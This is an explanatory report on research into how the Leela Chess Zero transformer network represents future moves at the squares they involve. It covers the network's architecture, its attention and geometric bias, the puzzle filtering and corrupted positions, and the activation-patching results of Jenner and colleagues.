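# How Leela Chess Zero represents future moves at the squares they involve

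## Leela Chess Zero, look-ahead and how it is tested

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine whose neural network keeps a separate vector, a list of numbers, for each of the board's 64 squares. In tactical positions, the vector for the square where a piece will land two moves later carries information the network needs to choose its current move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. When they overwrote that one vector partway through the computation, the probability the network assigned to the winning move often dropped sharply.

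### The engine and its network

A traditional chess engine works by tree search. It tries a move, then the replies to it, then the replies to those, and scores the positions at the ends of the branches with an evaluation function. Programmers used to write that function by hand, but most current engines use a small neural network instead. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in the 2010s, took a different approach, combining a deep neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which returns most often to the moves that look best so far (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*). Leela Chess Zero began in 2018 as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

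The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy gives a probability for every legal move, and the value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the search uses the policy as a first guess about which moves to explore and the value to score each position it reaches. It visits moves more often if they have a higher policy probability or better predicted results, and at the end the engine plays the move with the most visits.

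The engine plays games against itself using search. For every position in those games, training moves the network's policy towards the share of search visits each move received, and its value towards the game's final result. The version of the network studied in most of the research was trained this way on games played by an earlier network. It therefore learned to produce in one step an answer that a search had reached by evaluating, typically, hundreds of positions. The training objective does not specify how the network should arrive at that answer.

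With its search running, the engine is among the strongest in the world. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) lists several tournaments in which versions of it finished ahead of Stockfish, the usual champion. Those results reveal little about the network itself, because the search explicitly steps through future positions and would account for much of the foresight in the engine's play. Researchers therefore switch the search off and take the move with the highest probability in the policy. The network then runs only once, on the current position, so any look-ahead that remains must happen within that single pass. Jenner and colleagues call the network run this way "Leela", and the rest of this report does the same.

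Leela is still strong without the search. A Lichess bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller network reached ratings above 2600, which Jenner and colleagues place clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs. Monroe and colleagues tested a newer network of 191 million parameters on 10,000 chess puzzles, and it solved 93.5% of them from the policy alone. It solved 97.2% when a program ran it on the position after each legal move and picked the move with the best value. The program itself looks one move ahead in that second setting, so the policy is better for studying look-ahead inside the network.

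### Look-ahead, heuristics and search

Jenner and colleagues use the following puzzle as an example throughout their paper. White is to move, and the black king is in the corner on h8. White's only winning move is knight to g6, which gives check. Black must take the knight with a pawn, because the white queen covers g8, where the king could otherwise go. The capture opens the h-file, and the white rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate.

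A "move" here means one turn by one side, which chess players call a half-move or ply. The knight's jump is the first move, the pawn's capture is the second and the rook's mate is the third, so the player makes the odd-numbered moves and the opponent makes the even-numbered ones. Every move has a source square, which the piece leaves, and a target square, where it lands. The first and second moves both have g6 as their target, since the pawn captures the knight there, and the third move's target is h4. The sequence, with best play by both sides, is called the principal variation.

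Leela picks the knight move without playing any of this out. One possible explanation is look-ahead, meaning that the network represents the rook arriving on h4 and this representation raises the probability of the knight move. Another is that the network relies on many heuristics, or rules of thumb about the current position. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could learn to favour such forks from their geometry without computing what happens next. In this puzzle, a heuristic might be that a knight jump to g6 is promising when the king is on h8, a queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file.

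Human players and hand-written programs need look-ahead to play this well, so it is plausible that a network of similar strength has learned some. However, Jenner and colleagues point to earlier studies of residual networks, the broad family that includes Leela's design. Those studies suggest that such networks tend to add up the results of many shallow computations and improve their predictions gradually, roughly as a large collection of heuristics would. Playing strength alone cannot show whether a network uses look-ahead, since enough good heuristics could also make it play this well. Chess is a convenient setting for studying the question because people have written chess programs for decades and know what the relevant reasoning involves.

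In an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner defined look-ahead broadly as representing specific moves that the network is likely to make a little way into the future and using them to decide on its current move. A network that represented the rook move but did not use it to choose its current move would not meet this definition. The definition does not specify an algorithm. The network might start from the mate on h4 and work back to the knight move that prepares it, or it might consider several first moves and judge each by its best follow-up. Jenner said explicitly that the 2024 experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

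Search within a single pass requires looking ahead along several lines and comparing them. Jenner (2024) distinguished this from look-ahead alone in a post that shares the paper's title, and described a case that falls between the two. A network could follow one promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move it had never examined. That would be look-ahead, but hardly search. In the puzzle, representing the knight sacrifice, the capture and the mate would be enough for look-ahead. Search would also require representing what follows a different first move and comparing the outcomes. The 2024 paper claims only look-ahead. Jenner suspected that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but had only anecdotal evidence at the time.

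The boundary between look-ahead and heuristics is much less clear. In the comments on Jenner's post, one reader argued that a pattern can span several moves and include conditions such as "no black knight on g2 guards h4". Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead blend into each other, and the question is still unsettled. Look-ahead also does not guarantee the right move, since Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which Leela represents the winning line but plays something else.

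### Vectors, layers and attention

Leela is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer treats its input as a set of tokens and keeps a vector for each one. Tokens in a language model are words or pieces of words, but in Leela they are the 64 squares of the board, so g6 and h4 each have their own vector.

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, applied in sequence. Each layer computes an update for every square's vector and adds it to that vector. A square's residual stream is its vector after any given layer. An activation is any number, or group of numbers, that the network computes while processing a particular position. Activations change with each new position, unlike the network's parameters, which are fixed after training.

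Squares exchange information through attention. Every layer contains a number of attention heads that work in parallel. For each square, called the "query", a head computes a weight for all 64 squares on the board, called the "keys", including the query itself. The head then combines information from the keys in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the query square's vector. In an example from Monroe and colleagues, taken from a newer network of the same general design, the query is c1, which holds a white rook. One part of the attention score favours squares a rook's move away and another favours important pieces. Together they direct attention from c1 to a black knight on c5, which is pinned, meaning it cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it.

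A single head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such weights, called attention entries, for each position. The entry with g6 as query and h4 as key sets how much information moves from h4 to g6 in that head. Entries of this kind are of special interest because Leela computes a move's final score from only the vectors of its source and target squares. Information about the rook's arrival on h4 can therefore affect the knight move's score only if it travels from h4 to one of the knight's two squares by the end of the last layer.

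### Probes, patching and ablation

The simplest way to find out what a vector holds is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from the network's activations. Researchers run the network on many positions where they know the fact, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. McGrath and colleagues did this with AlphaZero in 2022. Their probes detected the "bishop pair" (still having both bishops) most clearly in the middle and late layers and late in training, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) recounts. The bishop pair is a fact about the current position, but to test for look-ahead, the probe has to predict something that has not happened yet, such as the target square of the third move. The prediction must also have a single correct answer, so researchers look for puzzles in which the player has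 only one winning move at each turn and the opponent has one obvious reply. If Black had two good answers to the knight move, White's third move would depend on which one Black chose.

When a probe succeeds on positions it has not seen before, the activations contain the information in a form that a small model can extract. But the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. Experimenters check for this by training the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. Even if the information is present, the network may not use it. Jenner told Filan that the probe results alone would have been suggestive evidence of look-ahead but hard to interpret.

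To show that Leela uses the information it represents, an experimenter has to interfere with the computation. Activation patching does this with a second position. The experimenter first runs Leela on the original puzzle and records the probability of the correct move. The experimenter then runs Leela on the corrupted position, a slightly altered board where, for example, one pawn is missing and the winning move no longer works, and stores the activations. In a third run, again on the original puzzle, the experimenter replaces one activation, such as the vector of h4 after a certain layer, with the stored one from the corrupted position and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the correct move loses much of its probability, the vector at h4 must have carried information that differs between the two positions and that Leela's output depends on. The alteration to the board has to be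 small and well chosen, because almost every activation would differ between two very different positions, and the result would not be evidence about look-ahead in particular.

Ablation sets an activation or an attention entry to zero to see how the output changes, and it doesn't require a second position. Because it can act on a single number, it is well suited to testing which routes information takes between squares. For example, zeroing only the entry that carries information from h4 to g6 cuts that connection in one head without directly changing either square's vector.

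Almost any damage to a network can make its play worse, so a drop in performance means little until the experimenter compares it with the drop from similar damage elsewhere, such as on a random square. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, notes that patching captures direct effects but may miss those that many components share, while a probe can find information that the network does not necessarily use for its final choice. Jenner made a related point to Filan. The probe is plainly about future moves but shows only a correlation. The interventions show causes, but connecting them with future moves takes a statistical argument, since h4 could matter in one puzzle for some reason unrelated to the rook's arrival. The third move lands on different squares in different puzzles, so if that square consistently matters far more than the others,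 the most likely reason is its role in the coming line.

### Measuring an effect in log odds

Nearly all the experiments on Leela measure an effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move. If Leela gives that move probability p, the move's odds are p/(1 − p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of those odds.

Suppose the correct move starts with a probability of 50%, so its odds are 1 and its log odds are 0. An intervention that lowers the log odds by 1.5 divides the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The odds fall to about 0.22, and the probability falls to 0.22/1.22, or about 18%. The same reduction in log odds takes a move from 90% to about 67%, or from 99% to about 96%.

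The measure fits the way Leela produces its policy. The network computes a score for every move and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the correct move's score drops by 1.5 and all other scores stay the same, its log odds fall by exactly 1.5. Differences in log odds therefore show damage to a move that Leela was almost certain to play, which a count of solved puzzles would miss. However, Jenner told Filan that the effects are large where they occur but not consistent, with some puzzles showing none, so a moderate average can combine puzzles in which the correct move becomes much less likely with others in which nothing changes.

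## How Leela keeps a separate vector for each square

Most of the experiments on look-ahead use one network, T82-768x15x24h. As its name indicates, it has a vector of 768 numbers for each square and 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. T82 was the strongest network the Leela Chess Zero project officially supported when Jenner and colleagues began their work. The project's download page, *Best Networks*, also lists newer networks and identifies a version of BT4 as the one the project enters in engine competitions.

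Jenner and colleagues and Cruz used the same lightly retrained copy of T82, which does not need the earlier positions of the game. Sandmann and colleagues used the original. Lin, Jin and colleagues studied BT4, which has wider vectors and more heads, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Monroe and colleagues trained two other networks, Leela-CF to play as strongly as possible and Maia-3 to predict human moves. In an earlier paper, Monroe and Chalmers analysed a network named CF-240M.

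| Network | Layers | Width | Parameters | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T82, retrained to work without past positions | 15 | 768 | about 95 or 109 million | Jenner and colleagues; Cruz |
| T82, original | 15 | 768 | about 95 or 109 million | Sandmann and colleagues |
| BT4 | 15 | 1,024 | 191 million | Lin and colleagues |
| Leela-CF | 15 | 1,024 | 191 million | Monroe and colleagues (playing strength) |
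| Maia-3 | 8 | 1,024 | 79 million | Monroe and colleagues (human moves, attention) |
| CF-240M | 15 | 1,024 | 243 million | Monroe and Chalmers |

All of these networks keep one vector per square. They differ in their training and in how they handle the board's geometry, so a result from one may not hold for the others.

### From the board to 64 vectors

The input to T82 includes 12 grids of 8 × 8 cells, one for each type of piece on each side. The grid for the player's rooks has a 1 on every square that holds one of those rooks and a 0 everywhere else. Other grids hold facts about the whole board, such as castling rights, and each has the same value in all 64 cells. The values at a single square across all the grids form that square's list of numbers. In the example puzzle, the list for d4 has a 1 in the entry for the player's rooks and a 0 in the other 11 piece entries.

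The grids distinguish the player's pieces from the opponent's, whatever their colours, and the encoding turns the board so that the player's side is always at the same end. A tactic for White and the matching tactic for Black produce the same 12 grids, so the network does not have to learn everything twice. Each of the 64 vectors also belongs to a square as seen from the player's side, so when Black is to move, a researcher has to turn the board back to find the vector for h4.

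The piece grids give the contents of a square but not its location, and attention alone does not account for the order of the tokens. Each square therefore also receives a positional code of 64 numbers, one for every square on the board. An entry is 1 if some type of piece could move between the two squares in one move, ignoring any pieces in the way, and 0 if none could. The entry for the square itself is −1. From h4, a rook could reach 14 squares, a bishop seven more and a knight another four, so the code for h4 has 25 ones. These include the entry for g6, which is a knight's move away, while the entry for a1 is 0. The code for each square is the same in every position. Jenner and colleagues doubt that the exact choice of code matters much, because the network can learn to recode it.

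A learned map, the same for every square, then turns each square's list and positional code into its first vector of 768 numbers. No information passes between squares at this stage, so if an experimenter removes one pawn, only the first vector for that pawn's square changes. Any difference that later appears on another square must have come through the layers, which makes T82 convenient for patching.

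In BT3 and BT4, each square's vector starts out with information about all the pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress*, a 2024 post by the developers, explains that these networks also pass the contents of the whole board through a learned map and add the result to every square's input. The developers made this change because the first attention layer seemed to be doing very little, and they estimate that it makes a network play as if it were 15% larger.

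### Removing the game's history

The original T82 takes the current position and the seven before it as input. For each of these eight positions, a square has 13 numbers, 12 for the pieces and one that marks a repetition, which makes 104. Another eight numbers cover castling rights, the side to move, the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and two constants left over from the convolutional networks. The total is 112 numbers per square, before the positional code.

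The history of earlier positions complicates activation patching, because the corrupted position needs a believable history too. If a pawn is missing, the earlier positions have to account for its absence. Jenner and colleagues tried filling the history with zeros, with copies of the current position, and with an invented sequence of legal positions. Leela's output usually changed little, but in some puzzles it changed a great deal, and they could not tell why. In such a puzzle, an effect measured by patching might come from the odd history rather than the missing pawn.

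The researchers solved the problem by training the network further until it behaved the same with or without a history, then ran all their experiments without one. The fine-tuned network matched the original on the puzzles and in head-to-head games. Some attention heads they had already interpreted seemed to serve the same function afterwards, though they checked this only informally.

Sandmann and colleagues returned to the original network because it is the one people play against. Lichess takes its puzzles from real games, so the researchers downloaded and replayed each game to recover the true history. Only their corrupted positions had no history of their own. Each version of the network represents the winning line in some puzzles but plays something else, so the fine-tuning did not cause this.

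### Attention in both directions

In each of the 15 layers, attention moves information between squares, and then a small feed-forward network processes each square's vector separately. Within a single layer, any square can receive information from any other, so g6 can receive information from h4 while h4 receives information from g6. By contrast, in a language model that predicts the next word, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Leela's 360 heads together have about 1.5 million attention entries for each board position.

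To set these entries, a head computes a short query vector q and a short key vector k from the vector of every square. The score for query square i and key square j is

score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √32 + b(i, j)

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and 32 is their length in T82. The last term, b(i, j), is a bias for that pair of squares. The softmax function turns the 64 scores of each query square into weights that add up to 1, and these weights are the attention entries.

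T82 relies on attention more heavily than most transformers do. Its feed-forward networks expand each vector from 768 numbers to only 1,024, while other transformers commonly expand vectors to four times their width. The developers found that larger feed-forward networks hardly improved play.

Leela also differs from most current transformers in where it applies normalisation, an operation that rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard spread. The usual design normalises only the copy of the vector that enters each part of a layer, so the residual stream remains a plain running sum. Leela normalises the residual stream itself. After each attention or feed-forward step, the new vector for a square is

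h_new = Norm(2.34 · h + update)

where h is the old vector and the constant, which keeps training stable, is the fourth root of twice the number of layers. A contribution from the first layer therefore goes through up to 30 normalisations before it reaches the output. This complicates any method that splits the final vector into contributions from separate layers, or that feeds an intermediate vector directly into the policy head, and Sandmann and colleagues had to adapt such a method for their own study. Patching is unaffected, since it replaces the whole vector as it stands after a given layer. The normalisation works on each square separately, so it does not carry information across the board.

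### Smolgen and the geometric attention bias

The bias term b(i, j) supplies the geometry that the dot product handles poorly. For example, d4 and h4 are close for a rook although they are four files apart. The developers first trained one fixed number for every pair of squares in each head, which made the network play as if it were 50% larger. But the importance of a connection also depends on the position. Distant squares influence each other less when locked pawns block the centre than when the board is open.

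The developers therefore replaced the fixed numbers with a module they named smolgen, which computes new biases for each position. *Transformer Progress* gives typical sizes. The module first reduces each square's vector to 32 numbers and joins the results into one list of 2,048. It compresses this list into 256 numbers that summarise the whole board, and from the summary it computes 256 coefficients for each head. The coefficients then mix 256 templates, each of which is a 64 × 64 grid with one value for every pair of squares:

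b(i, j) = c₁T₁(i, j) + c₂T₂(i, j) + … + c₂₅₆T₂₅₆(i, j)

All heads and layers share the templates T, but the coefficients c vary with the head, the layer and the position. The developers estimate that smolgen makes the network play as if it were 50% larger and slows it by only 10%.

The shared templates may also explain why the published sizes of T82 disagree. Jenner and colleagues give 109 million parameters, and Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million. With the sizes above, the templates contain about 1.05 million parameters, and all 15 layers share one set. Counting that set once for each layer would add 14.7 million parameters, which is close to the difference of about 14 million between the two figures.

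Jenner and colleagues could mostly ignore smolgen because their experiments work with the final attention entries, regardless of how much the dot product and the bias each contributed. Smolgen still matters when interpreting a patching result, because its board summary draws on all 64 squares. Replacing the vector at h4 can therefore also change the attention between two other squares.

Monroe and colleagues, who call the same kind of module "geometric attention bias", compared its contribution to the attention scores with that of the dot product. They ran Maia-3 on 30,000 positions from online blitz games. For each query square in each head, they separated the row of 64 scores into the part from the bias and the part from the dot product. They then calculated the correlations between such rows, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

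| Rows compared | Bias | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Same query square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different query squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias row for h4 is therefore much the same from position to position, but it has nothing in common with the row for g6. It mostly encodes relations that belong to the square, such as which squares are a rook's move away. The dot-product rows for h4 and g6 are similar within one position, and both change when the position changes. They mostly pick out squares that matter to the whole board, such as those with important pieces. Adding the bias and the dot product gives each square its own selection of the important squares, which is how the rook on c1 in the earlier example came to attend to the pinned knight.

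These figures are averages over all heads, and individual heads may differ. They also come from a network that was trained on human games and has about half as many layers as T82. A correlation of 0.770 still allows the bias to adapt. In one head of Leela-CF, the bias covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves in the endgame. By contrast, Monroe and Chalmers found that in CF-240M, whose position encoding does not depend on the board, heads for a particular piece's movement keep their pattern even after that piece has left the board.

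The adaptive geometric attention bias also improves play. Monroe and colleagues trained small networks of about 4 million parameters that differed mainly in how they encode position. The network with the adaptive bias solved 64.2% of a set of puzzles, compared with 63.2% for one with a fixed bias based on the distance between squares and 61.0% for one with a simple learned code for each square.

### The score of a move

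After the last layer, the policy head turns the 64 vectors into scores for moves. It computes two new vectors for every square, each with 768 numbers. One represents the square as the start of a move and the other represents it as the destination. The score, or logit, of a move from square i to square j is their dot product:

logit(i → j) = s(i) · t(j)

Here s(i) depends only on the final vector of the source square and t(j) only on the final vector of the target square. In the puzzle, the rook's move has the logit s(d4) · t(h4), and the knight's move has the logit s(i) · t(g6), where i is the knight's current square. The policy head computes the logits for all 4,096 pairs of squares at once, discards the illegal moves and applies softmax to the rest. Pawn promotions need extra computation because the two squares do not determine which piece the pawn becomes.

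Training under this design favors having information about a move at that move's own squares by the last layer. Suppose the search that generated the training data strongly preferred the knight move, but the network gave it a low probability. Training can correct this by raising the knight move's logit, which depends on only two of the 64 final vectors. The other 62 can affect the move's probability only by changing the logits of other moves. In BT4, Lin and colleagues found that the features that influence a move gather on its source and target squares in the later layers.

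Leela uses the final vector at a square to score several moves. Every move that lands on g6 uses the same t(g6), and every move by the knight uses the same s. If the knight's move to g6 is good, the vector at g6 must therefore encode this in a form that raises the score when combined with the vector at the knight's square, but not when combined with the vector at another piece's square.

T82's value head reduces each of the 64 vectors to 32 numbers and joins the results into one list. Information at any square can contribute to the value, so this head does not push the network to store information at particular squares.

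### Where a future move could be stored

The policy head does not directly require the network to store information about the third move at h4. Leela scores only candidates for the present move, and the last-layer vector at h4 contributes to the scores of those that start or end there. In the middle layers, the network could use d4, where the rook stands now, or h8, beside the black king, to store information about the rook's later arrival on h4. It could also use a square that plays no part in the tactic or spread the information over many squares. Any of these would work if attention moved the information to the knight move's squares before the policy head computed the scores.

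Some features of the design make it likely that Leela stores information about a square in that square's vector. Each vector starts with the contents of its own square, and each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The layers also apply the same weights to every square, so a rule such as "record in each square's vector which pieces may move there" would work across the whole board. Sandmann and colleagues note that transformers tend to keep information about a token at that token's position.

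Some information may also be stored at squares it doesn't concern. When the developers examined layer 12 of BT4, they found that in about half the heads, squares attended to b2, b4 and a3 for no apparent chess reason. They suggested that these three squares might collect information about the whole board and pass it on to the others, in which case the vector at a3 would contain much that is unrelated to a3.

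Whether Leela stores future moves at their own squares therefore has to be tested. The policy head leads the network to represent the present move at its source or target square, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers represent later moves the same way. In the puzzle, replacing the vector at h4 partway through the network should then lower the probability of the knight move far more than replacing the vector at most other squares. A failed prediction would not have ruled out look-ahead, since the network could have been keeping the same information somewhere else.

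## Patching one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues tested their guess on 22,500 puzzles by replacing the vector of a single square after a single layer each time. Leaving aside the squares they expected to matter because of the network's design, the target square of the third move had by far the largest effect in the middle layers. The June 2024 preprint and the final NeurIPS version report the same numbers for this experiment.

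### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

The puzzles come from the chess website Lichess, which generates them automatically. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage, and only one move keeps it. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles whose solutions were at least three moves long, most of them two moves by the player with one reply in between.

Many Lichess puzzles are easy. In the team's early experiments on unfiltered puzzles, the results were noisy and the effects often small, as Jenner recalled in the post about the paper. He thought the reason was that simple pattern matching could solve too many of the puzzles. The team therefore added a second, much weaker network to the experiment. This was Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, roughly 250 times fewer than Leela has. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

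- The weak network gives each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The researchers check the third move by playing the first two moves and running the networks on the resulting position. In the example puzzle, Leela must assign the rook's mate a probability of at least 50% after the pawn takes the knight. This check doesn't show whether Leela already represents the mate in the starting position.

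The limit on the weak network removes puzzles that shallow heuristics can solve. It applies to every move the player must make, so a puzzle with a surprising sacrifice and an obvious follow-up is also excluded. Requiring a forced reply ensures there is a single third move to look for. "Forced" here means that even a weak network finds the reply, though the opponent may have other legal moves.

Because the researchers use only puzzles that Leela solves, they know which line to look for. In the preprint, Jenner and colleagues argued that if Leela fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line. In the final version, they make the weaker argument that Leela might be representing a wrong line, and there are too many wrong lines to know which one to look for. Sandmann and colleagues later found that Leela represents the best line in thousands of puzzles it gets wrong,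 which justified the change.

Only 2.5% of the original puzzles met all the conditions. The researchers chose the thresholds by judging whether a few puzzles seemed interesting, and did not adjust the thresholds in response to the patching results. They could have used Lichess's difficulty ratings, but those are calculated from people's attempts, and a puzzle that is hard for a person may not be hard for a network.

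Both versions of the paper by Jenner and colleagues give the limit on the player's moves as 10% and the minimum for the reply as 50%. Cruz, who used the same puzzles, attributes thresholds of 5% and 70% to Jenner and colleagues. With either pair of thresholds, the puzzles are hard for a small network and have an obvious reply.

### Making the corrupted positions

For each puzzle, the researchers wanted a corrupted position that was nearly identical but in which the winning move no longer worked, for a reason that a shallow heuristic would miss. Patching gave much more informative results with corrupted positions they made by hand than with a random puzzle as the second position. They then wrote a program to find suitable changes automatically.

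The program makes a single change to the original board. It can add a pawn of either colour to an empty square, remove a pawn, or move any piece other than a pawn to an empty square. It discards illegal positions, which typically leaves a few hundred candidates. The researchers left out other changes, such as moving a pawn or adding a knight, to keep the number of candidates manageable. The changes they allowed almost always included a suitable one.

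The program then runs both networks on the candidates and applies three filters. Leela's probability for the original solution must fall below 10%, because patching can only have an effect if the two positions lead to different outputs. The weak network's log odds for the same move must fall by no more than 0.2, which would take a move from 10% to about 8.3%. Larger falls often came from crude changes, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece was about to land. Finally, the change must not raise Leela's estimate of the player's win probability minus loss probability by more than 0.1. Otherwise the original move might lose probability only because the player could now take the opponent's queen.

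From the remaining candidates, the program picks the one that least changes the weak network's probabilities across all moves. It measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The chosen position therefore changes Leela's answer while leaving the weak network's almost the same.

In the example puzzle, the change is on h6. That square must be empty in the original, because it lies between the king and the rook that gives mate from h4. The only permitted change to a single empty square is adding a pawn. With a pawn on h6, White can still give up the knight on g6 and Black can still take it, but the rook no longer gives check from h4, so White has lost a knight for nothing.

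### The procedure

The experiment applies the patch to every square at every layer. Let p be the probability that Leela gives the correct move in the original puzzle. For each layer L and each square i, the researchers replace that square's vector after layer L with the one from the corrupted position and record the new probability, p(i, L). The effect of the square at that layer is the fall in log odds:

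effect(i, L) = log[p / (1 − p)] − log[p(i, L) / (1 − p(i, L))]

An effect of zero means the replacement made no difference, and a negative effect means it made the correct move more likely. Each puzzle needs 960 patched runs, so the full set needs about 21.6 million.

Because of the filters, Leela gives the correct move a probability of at least 50% in the original position (log odds of 0 or more) and less than 10% in the corrupted position (log odds below −2.2). Replacing all 64 vectors after the same layer would therefore lower the log odds by about 2.2 or more, since the later layers would only have information from the corrupted position. If replacing a single vector lowers the log odds by a similar amount, that vector carries much of the difference between the two positions that matters for the move.

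### The knight sacrifice, layer by layer

In the example puzzle, replacing the vector at h6 has the largest effect in an early layer. In the middle layers, the largest effect comes from replacing the vector at h4, where the rook will give mate, and in the late layers from replacing the one at g6, where the knight lands.

The network's design explains why h6 and g6 matter. At first, the vectors for the two positions differ only at h6, and little of that difference can have spread to other squares after a few layers. At the end, the network uses the vector at g6 directly to score the knight move.

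The h4 square is empty on both boards, and the policy head doesn't use its vector directly to score the knight move. Yet by the middle layers, the vector at h4 differs between the two positions in a way that affects whether Leela plays the knight move. The pawn on h6 causes this difference, which most likely reflects whether a rook moving to h4 would give mate.

Sandmann and colleagues followed the same puzzle through the original T82 by passing each layer's vectors to the policy head to see which move the network would have chosen at that stage. At layer 4, a rook move to c4, attacking the black queen, had a probability of 69%. The knight move stayed below 10% through layer 7 and became the top choice at layer 9 with only 15%. Its probability was 16% at layer 10, 35% at layer 11 and 53% at layer 12, then dipped to 33% before finishing at 71%.

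The knight move's probability rises steeply at about the layers where the largest patching effects shift from the third move's target square to the first move's. At layer 10, the policy head still gives the knight move little probability, and patching typically shows important information at the third move's target. At layer 12, the knight move has more than half the probability. This is consistent with information about the mate reaching g6 between these layers, but the rise was measured on a single puzzle, and the two experiments used slightly different copies of the network.

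### Averages over all puzzles

The averages over the whole set show the same sequence. The altered square has the largest effect in the early layers, the third move's target stands out in the middle layers, and the first move's target has the largest effect in the late layers. At layer 10 (counting from 0), replacing the vector at the third move's target lowers the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88 ± 0.04 (two standard errors).

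For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima average 0.55 ± 0.01 at layer 10. The comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of the 61 squares has the largest effect in each puzzle, whereas the square it is compared with is always the third move's target. A randomly chosen square would have a much smaller effect.

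A fall of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6, and a fall of 0.55 divides them by about 1.7. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts:

| Probability before patching | After a fall of 1.88 | After a fall of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 37% |
| 70% | 26% | 57% |
| 90% | 58% | 84% |
| 99% | 94% | 98% |

The experiment measures how much the move's score depends on a square. Patching a square with a large effect on the score does not always change the move Leela plays. If Leela is almost certain of a move, an average-sized effect will not stop it from playing that move.

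The effect also varies widely between puzzles. With 22,500 puzzles and a standard error of about 0.02, the standard deviation must be about 3, which is larger than the average. A puzzle one standard deviation above the average loses about 4.9 in log odds, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to below 1%. Jenner told Filan that the team had manually checked some of the puzzles that showed no effect and could usually find a reason, but he accepted that such explanations might not convince a reader. The small standard error means that the average is precise, but it is little help in judging how often the third move's square matters.

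In the final version of the paper, but not the preprint, Jenner and colleagues repeated the experiment with the value head, measuring the fall in the log odds of winning. They found broadly the same pattern. The value head takes information from all 64 squares, so the importance of the third move's target square does not depend on how the policy head scores moves. But the two heads share all 15 layers, so the researchers expected this agreement, and it adds little independent evidence of look-ahead.

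In the last layer, the effect of the other squares rises again. Cruz found that the square responsible is usually the target of the move Leela rates highest in the corrupted position. Suppose that with the pawn on h6, that move is queen to d3. Putting the corrupted vector for d3 into the last layer can raise the queen move's score, which lowers the knight move's probability after the softmax. This late rise reflects competition between present moves, so it does not mean that those squares hold information about later moves.

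### The opponent's reply and the source squares

The target square of the second move, Black's capture in the example, showed no comparable effect. The example puzzle cannot be used to check this, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6, so Jenner and colleagues looked at puzzles in which the first two moves have different targets. The second move's target is then one of the "other squares", and even the largest effect among these squares is small compared with that of the first move's target. Cruz sorted the puzzles into finer groups and also found none in which a separate target for the opponent's reply had a significant direct effect.

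Jenner and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, the filters keep only puzzles with an obvious reply, so Leela may not need to store much about it. Second, removing information about the opponent's best reply may not make the player's first move look worse. For example, if Leela lost the information that Black can take the knight, a knight check on g6 would seem at least as attractive as before.

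Another explanation is that patching can only reveal information that differs between the two positions. With a pawn on h6, Black can still take on g6. If Leela represents this capture the same way on both boards, replacing the vector at g6 with its corrupted version leaves that information in place. Cruz's probes could predict the opponent's moves from Leela's activations, so the lack of an effect does not mean that Leela fails to represent the reply.

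The effects appeared mainly at the target squares rather than the source squares, even for the first move, and Jenner and colleagues do not know why. The formula for a move's score gives neither square priority, so Leela seems to have learned this asymmetry during training.

Cruz checked whether the source squares had an effect in certain kinds of puzzle that did not show up in the average. He took puzzles in which the opponent captures on the first move's target square and grouped them by which source squares coincided with other squares in the line. No group showed a significant effect at a source square, and the groups' results were similar to those of the whole set. The source squares still matter for finding the move, since a rook elsewhere might not reach h4. But in these experiments, the information Leela uses about the rook's later move is mostly not at d4.

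### What the choice of puzzles does to the result

The filters change the mix of puzzles as well as their difficulty. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the first and second moves have the same target square, compared with 47% in the original collection. Most of these are sacrifices, in which the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. The weak network is probably worse at finding sacrifices, so keeping the puzzles it gets wrong raises their share. An effect that occurred only with sacrifices could then look like a general feature of Leela.

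Jenner and colleagues split the puzzles accordingly, into about 18,700 with the same target and 3,800 with different ones. Patching has a similar pattern of effects in both groups, but the effects are generally much stronger when the targets are the same. The researchers suggest that sacrifices may matter more to Leela's look-ahead, or that some of the components they studied specialise in sacrifices.

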